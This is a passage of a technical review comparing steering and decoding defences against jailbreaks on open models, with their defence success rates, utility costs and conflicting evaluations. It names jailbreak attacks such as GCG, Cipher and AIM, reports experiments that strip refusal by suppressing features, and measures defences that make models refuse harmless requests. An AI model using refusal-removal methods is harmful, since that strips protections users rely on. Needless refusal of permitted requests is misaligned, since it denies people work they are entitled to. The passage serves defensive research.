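
h ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ, with most of the fⱼ equal to zero

Researchers call each direction vⱼ a feature and hope it matches a recognisable concept. The dictionary can have more features than the hidden state has dimensions. Sparse Activation Steering, by Bayat and colleagues, steers with these features. Changing a single feature is sparse in this sense, even though vⱼ may have non-zero entries in every dimension. Conversely, Jailbreak Antidote's masked vector may affect hundreds of features.

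Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) showed in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* that whether sparse features give cleaner control depends heavily on the comparison. On Gemma-2-9B, they compared a sparse method, which suppresses the features most aligned with refusal at one layer, with dense steering, which uses the whole refusal direction. They matched the two methods by how much each changed the hidden states, and counted answers that were both unsafe and coherent. When dense steering acted on all layers, the sparse method produced 7 to 10 percentage points more such answers for the same total change, so it seemed the more efficient way to remove refusal.

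The sparse method lost its advantage when Luo and colleagues restricted dense steering to the same layer. For the largest change they compared, dense steering then produced unsafe answers to 49.6% of prompts, compared with 20.9% for the sparse method. The earlier comparison favoured the sparse method because dense steering had spread its changes thinly over the whole model. Sparse features also had a large advantage on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B, but the team tested them there only against dense steering on all layers.

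Their experiment on adding refusal is closer to what Jailbreak Antidote does. Without steering, Gemma-2-9B complied with 90.8% of the harmful prompts and solved 70% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Luo and colleagues looked for the smallest change that brought compliance down to 30%. At this level, dense steering lowered the GSM8K score by 3 points, while amplifying sparse features lowered it by 19. At the strongest setting, the sparse method almost eliminated harmful answers, but the GSM8K score fell to about 4%.

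Luo and colleagues do not cite Jailbreak Antidote, and their numbers do not apply to a mask over raw dimensions. Their method of comparison is still relevant because Shen and colleagues did not match the size of the change across values of k. A sparse intervention can also do damage that Shen and colleagues' usefulness tests would miss. When Luo and colleagues suppressed 1,600 random features, the score on GSM8K, a math test, fell from 70% to 38%, while the MMLU score fell by only about one point. Shen and colleagues ran no dedicated math test.

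### Where the model stores safety information

Shifting 5% of the dimensions can change the model's answer even if the model represents harmfulness across the whole hidden state, because later layers mix all the dimensions. Jailbreak Antidote therefore does not establish that safety information occupies few dimensions. A direct test would be to train a classifier on the other 95% and check whether it can still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. If it can, the information is not confined to the steered 5%.

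The later studies give mixed evidence. Cheng and colleagues conclude from the random removals that many dimensions carry the refusal signal redundantly. But they also built steering vectors by three methods and found that the most influential dimensions overlapped more than chance would predict, which suggests that some dimensions matter more than others.

Siu and colleagues argue that refusal lines up with individual dimensions, because their masked intervention almost stopped working after they randomly rotated the refusal direction. This is weak evidence, because a randomly rotated vector in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the original, and removing it would probably have little effect on refusal even without a mask.

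A study of risk detection gives a rough idea of how many dimensions are useful for *reading* safety information. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ForeSight*, predicted whether a model's finished answer would be harmful from its hidden states just after the first word or word-piece of that answer. At each layer they trained a linear classifier with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero, and kept the dimensions with the largest weights. On Llama-3.1-8B this left 39,284 of 92,160 values across the layers, or 43%. (The count does not fit their stated rule, which keeps the largest weights until they make up 35% of the total. Those could never number more than about 35% of the dimensions.)

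Selecting dimensions improved accuracy by about two points on one Llama test set and by 2.5 points on Mistral-7B. The benefit did not carry over reliably to new data. When Wang and colleagues trained on one benchmark and tested on four others, selection changed the scores little on three and lowered one score on the fourth by 11 points. Averaging groups of similar dimensions helped more. It reduced the input to 648 numbers, but computing them still required all 39,284 selected values.

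ForeSight does not cite Jailbreak Antidote either, and it provides little evidence on how many dimensions a defence must change. Its closest experiment to steering shifted hidden states away from the classifier's harm direction, which lowered the share of harmful answers from 79% to 70%, but a shift in a random direction lowered it to 74%. For detection, keeping too few dimensions made predictions worse, which suggests that useful safety information extends well beyond a small set of dimensions.

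## Control: one strength setting for every prompt

The strength α sets how far the hidden state moves. It is the setting an operator would adjust most often, and a new value takes effect on the next prompt without retraining. Jailbreak Antidote doesn't check whether a prompt is harmful, so it applies the same shift to a jailbreak and a request for a recipe.

### What α does

Shen and colleagues illustrate the effect with three prompts: a request for an anonymous letter calling a colleague's biracial marriage disgusting, a question about how people wrote such letters in the past, and a request for a letter celebrating the marriage. Without steering, the model refused to write the hateful letter but answered the question about the past. At α = 0.28, it refused both but still wrote the kind letter. At α = 0.51, it refused all three. Shen and colleagues warn that negative values weaken safety.

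Shen and colleagues also counted how many AlpacaEval answers began with a phrase such as "I cannot". On Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, these refusals became more common as the strength setting, α, rose, and the win rate fell.

The effect of a given α depends on the model. Shen and colleagues tested values from −0.5 to 0.5 on Llama-3-70B and from −12 to 16 on Gemma-2-9B. The safety direction has length 1 on every model, so the ranges probably differ because the hidden states differ in size. A setting of 0.5 is the highest value tested on Llama-3-70B but only 3% of the highest on Gemma-2-9B, so an operator has to find a suitable α for each new model.

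Simple algebra shows what a single setting cannot do. The position of a hidden state along the safety direction is hᵀd, and at a steered layer the method changes it to

h′ᵀd = hᵀd + α Σ mᵢdᵢ²

The added term is the same for every prompt, so steering shifts all prompts equally and preserves their order. Suppose the model refuses anything above 3, a jailbreak starts at 1, and an innocent question about poisons starts at 2. Any α that moves the jailbreak past 3 also makes the model refuse the innocent question. This holds only approximately in real models, because later layers can respond differently to the same push. One setting works well only if jailbreaks start closer to refusal than harmless requests do, as in the example of the letters.

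Shen and colleagues suggest adapting α to the context or to the model's confidence, but leave this to future work.

### SafeDecoding: a strength setting for word choice

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, also control safety with one number, but they apply it to the probabilities from which a model picks each token. They first fine-tune a copy of the model on a few dozen harmful requests paired with refusals. For each candidate token x, the method then combines the original model's probability p(x) with the copy's probability q(x):

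score(x) = p(x) + α [q(x) − p(x)]

The method scores only tokens that both models rank highly, then rescales the scores to sum to 1. With the default α of 3, a token whose probability is 0.20 in the original and 0.30 in the copy scores 0.20 + 3 × 0.10 = 0.50 before rescaling, while one that falls from 0.30 to 0.25 scores 0.15. By default, the method adjusts only the first two tokens, since the opening words largely determine whether an answer is a refusal.

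This α is also the same for every prompt, but its effect varies. When the two models' outputs match, q(x) − p(x) is zero, so α has no effect. The copy was trained to refuse harmful requests, so its outputs should still match the original's on most harmless ones. Jailbreak Antidote's adjustment does not shrink on harmless prompts in this way.

Xu and colleagues reported that SafeDecoding cut the success rate of the GCG attack on Vicuna-7B from 100% to 4%. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell by about 1% on Vicuna and 5% on Llama 2. Generation took 7% longer on Vicuna and 3% longer on Llama 2.

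Shen and colleagues criticise this kind of defence for needing a reference model and extra computation. The first objection is fair, because someone has to train and store that model, but 3% to 7% more computation is a small increase. They did not test Jailbreak Antidote against SafeDecoding, so their results don't show which works better.

### AdaSteer: measuring the prompt first

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AdaSteer* that no fixed strength suits every prompt. Some jailbreaks need stronger steering than others, and steering strong enough for the hardest ones makes the model refuse harmless requests. In their tests of Jailbreak Antidote on Qwen2.5-7B, the same setting raised the DSR against GCG from 88% to 100% but left it at 3% against ReNeLLM, an attack that hides harmful requests inside tasks such as editing a table.

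AdaSteer therefore measures where each prompt lies along two directions before it steers. Both are differences of means:

rejection direction = mean(harmful, refused) − mean(harmful, answered)

harmfulness direction = mean(harmless, answered) − mean(harmful, answered)

Despite its name, the harmfulness direction points towards harmless prompts. The method then adds two vectors, each with its own strength:

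h′ = h + λᵣvᵣ + λ꜀v꜀

The first vector pushes towards refusal and the second towards compliance. Each vector's strength is a straight-line function of the prompt's position, with upper and lower limits. For Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal strength is λᵣ = −0.02 × position − 1.2, kept between 0.08 and 0.22. AutoDAN attack prompts that the model would have answered have an average position of −74.8, which gives 0.30 and is reduced to the upper limit of 0.22. AlpacaEval's ordinary requests average −51.0, which gives −0.18 and is raised to the lower limit of 0.08. Even ordinary requests therefore get a small push towards refusal, which the compliance vector has to offset. The compliance vector's average strength was 0.22 on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.03 on AutoDAN.

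Both terms move the state along the same line, although Zhao and colleagues describe this as steering along two directions. In their formula, v꜀ is only the part of the harmfulness direction that lies along the rejection direction. The harmfulness direction mainly helps to decide how far the state moves. AdaSteer's advance over Jailbreak Antidote is therefore a strength that depends on the prompt, and much of that benefit comes from the compliance term. Removing the term hardly changed the DSR on Llama-3.1-8B, but the share of harmless requests that sound dangerous that the model answered fell from 98% to 74%.

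Averaged over seven attacks, Jailbreak Antidote reached a defense success rate of 76.57% on Llama-3.1-8B, 69.57% on Qwen2.5-7B and 41.57% on Gemma-2-9B. AdaSteer reached 91.86%, 91.71% and 85.86%. Jailbreak Antidote made the models answer 2 to 3 percentage points fewer of the harmless requests that sound dangerous. AdaSteer made Llama and Gemma answer more of them, but it made Qwen answer about 4 points fewer. Jailbreak Antidote's AlpacaEval win rates were 45.9, 42.9 and 47.3, lower than AdaSteer's on all three models.

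The comparison also included ROSE, a decoding defence that runs the model a second time with a prompt encouraging bad answers, then suppresses the words this prompt makes more likely. On Llama-3.1-8B, ROSE blocked slightly more attacks than Jailbreak Antidote (79.86%), but its win rate was only 2.8. SafeDecoding would probably do less damage because it intervenes on just the first two tokens.

AdaSteer had an advantage because Zhao and colleagues tuned its strengths on a validation set that included four role-play jailbreaks, none of them in the final test, while Jailbreak Antidote's direction comes from plain requests alone. They list AdaSteer's settings but not the α they used for Jailbreak Antidote in the main comparison. In an appendix, they vary Jailbreak Antidote's settings and report that safer settings made the model less useful and increased over-refusal. This makes a poor choice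 of α a less likely explanation for AdaSteer's lead. However, the appendix presents its results only as graphs and covers only Llama-3.1-8B, so it cannot explain the much lower score on Gemma.

### AlphaSteer: a push that vanishes for harmless prompts

*AlphaSteer* describes Jailbreak Antidote and similar defences as "largely heuristic". The complaint is that they rely on rules of thumb, such as keeping a vector's largest entries, with no theoretical reason to expect harmless prompts to stay unaffected. AlphaSteer replaces the fixed vector with one that it calculates from the hidden state itself:

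h′ = h + λΔh

Here Δ is a matrix that the team fit so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to a refusal vector r for malicious ones. For the harmless prompts, they use the null space of the harmless hidden states, meaning the directions in which none of those states has any component. If Δ acts only on the part of a state that lies in those directions, a harmless prompt produces no steering, however large λ is.

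For example, suppose that in two dimensions every harmless state has the form (x, 0) and a typical jailbreak is at (1, 2). The null space is then the second axis. If Δ multiplies r by half the second coordinate, it adds the full vector r to the jailbreak, half of r to a state at (1, 1), and nothing to any harmless state.

AlphaSteer uses about 14,000 harmless prompts, several times the number of dimensions in these models. With that many prompts, the hidden states will usually have at least a small component in every direction, leaving no exact null space. AlphaSteer therefore treats the directions in which harmless states extend least, typically 60% of all directions, as the null space. It chooses both that share and λ by rule of thumb, setting λ separately for each model. The theory also offers little protection to harmless prompts unlike those in the sample. AlphaSteer has a firmer basis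 than Jailbreak Antidote, but the word "heuristic" overstates the difference.

The table gives average DSRs over seven attacks, and a utility score that averages four tests: XSTest, AlpacaEval and two sets of math problems.

| Model | DSR, Jailbreak Antidote | DSR, AlphaSteer | Utility, no defence | Utility, Jailbreak Antidote | Utility, AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.94 | 91.93 | 67.1 | 64.0 | 67.3 |
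| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.09 | 97.29 | 77.6 | 63.9 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 43.94 | 98.20 | 63.8 | 53.4 | 62.4 |

The original tests did not cover math. In a separate test on 100 GSM8K problems, Jailbreak Antidote lowered the score from 96% to 78% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 79% to 68% on Gemma-2-9B, while the score on Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 81%. Steering can therefore damage abilities unrelated to safety, at least on some models and settings.

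The team also added their refusal vector to every prompt at the same strength. This blocked between 99% and 100% of attacks on all three models, but Llama-3.1-8B then answered only 4% of XSTest's harmless questions. A fixed vector can reach almost any DSR if the operator tolerates enough refusals, so a DSR at one α is hard to interpret without the utility score at that α. When the team varied the strength of the older methods, utility fell as DSR rose, but AlphaSteer's utility stayed roughly level.

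### Why the papers' scores disagree

The most recent scores for Jailbreak Antidote, in *TERM*, are almost certainly reused from an earlier measurement. TERM is a defence that rescales the model's own layer updates instead of adding a vector. Its table lists the same 21 scores for Jailbreak Antidote that Zhao and colleagues published, covering seven attacks on three models. Independent runs would be very unlikely to agree on all 21. The appendix mentions "matched evaluation settings" but gives no source for these scores.

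TERM's experiments suggest that the two papers' test settings did not match. In both papers' main tables, the undefended Llama-3.1-8B scores 0% against Cipher, an attack that encodes the request. Yet with either of two components disabled, TERM had a DSR of 99% against Cipher, although its average over all attacks was within 4 points of the undefended model's. Such a weakened defence is unlikely to have stopped nearly every Cipher prompt by itself. If TERM was tested with different prompts or its answers were judged differently, its average of 97.00% on this model is not comparable with Jailbreak Antidote's 76.57%.

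That leaves the original paper and two later measurements. The last column below shows the share of otherwise successful attacks that the defence stopped, calculated as (DSR with defence − DSR without) / (100 − DSR without).

| Model | Measured by | DSR, no defence | DSR, Jailbreak Antidote | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Shen and colleagues | 63.1 | 78.0 | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Zhao and colleagues | 38.1 | 76.6 | 62% |
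| Llama-3.1-8B | *AlphaSteer* | 48.0 | 76.9 | 56% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Shen and colleagues | 54.5 | 78.1 | 52% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Zhao and colleagues | 30.3 | 41.6 | 16% |
| Gemma-2-9B | *AlphaSteer* | 24.7 | 43.9 | 26% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the later papers reported almost the same score with Jailbreak Antidote as the original paper did, and a larger improvement over the undefended model. On Gemma-2-9B, they reported scores 34 to 37 points lower than the original paper's. Their scores for the undefended Gemma were also 24 to 30 points lower, so most of the difference probably has little to do with Jailbreak Antidote.

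Harder attacks are one likely reason. The later papers kept some of the original attacks but added requests hidden in ciphers, Base64 or code, and Zhao and colleagues added requests in languages that are rare in models' training data.

The papers also used different criteria for a successful attack. The original paper counted only answers rated 10. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the answer explicitly rejected the question, and *AlphaSteer* counted any answer with illegal or immoral instructions as a jailbreak, even if it also contained a refusal. A partly harmful answer would therefore usually count against the defence in the later papers but not in the original. Under the explicit-rejection test, a confused, harmless reply to a coded prompt could count as a failure, which may be why all three undefended models scored 0% against Cipher.

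Small differences in testing method can greatly change the results. Both later papers tested the role-play prompt AIM on 100 requests from the AdvBench collection, but undefended Qwen2.5-7B resisted it 92% of the time in one paper and 25% in the other.

The choice of attacks and judges may not fully explain the difference in results, because Jailbreak Antidote also stopped a smaller share of the successful attacks on Gemma. It may be weak against attacks that disguise the meaning of a request. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, it blocked 98% of GCG prompts on Gemma but only 1% of multilingual prompts and no Cipher prompts. But it also blocked only 6% of AIM prompts, which Shen and colleagues had included in their own tests.

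The later teams may also have configured the method badly for Gemma. A poor choice of layers is more plausible than a weak α, since the original paper does not say which layers to steer. An α suited to Llama would be far too small for Gemma, but in *AlphaSteer* the steering was strong enough to cut Gemma's AlpacaEval win rate to 36.8. The layer explanation is still a guess, because none of the papers tested it.

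Both later measurements come from researchers who were promoting a rival method and had more reason to tune their own. The measurements are also not fully independent, since Weixiang Zhao, An Zhang and Tat-Seng Chua co-wrote both papers. The Llama results suggest that the teams did not put Jailbreak Antidote at a disadvantage in every test. Scoring one set of Gemma answers with all three judges would show how much of the gap comes from the judging.
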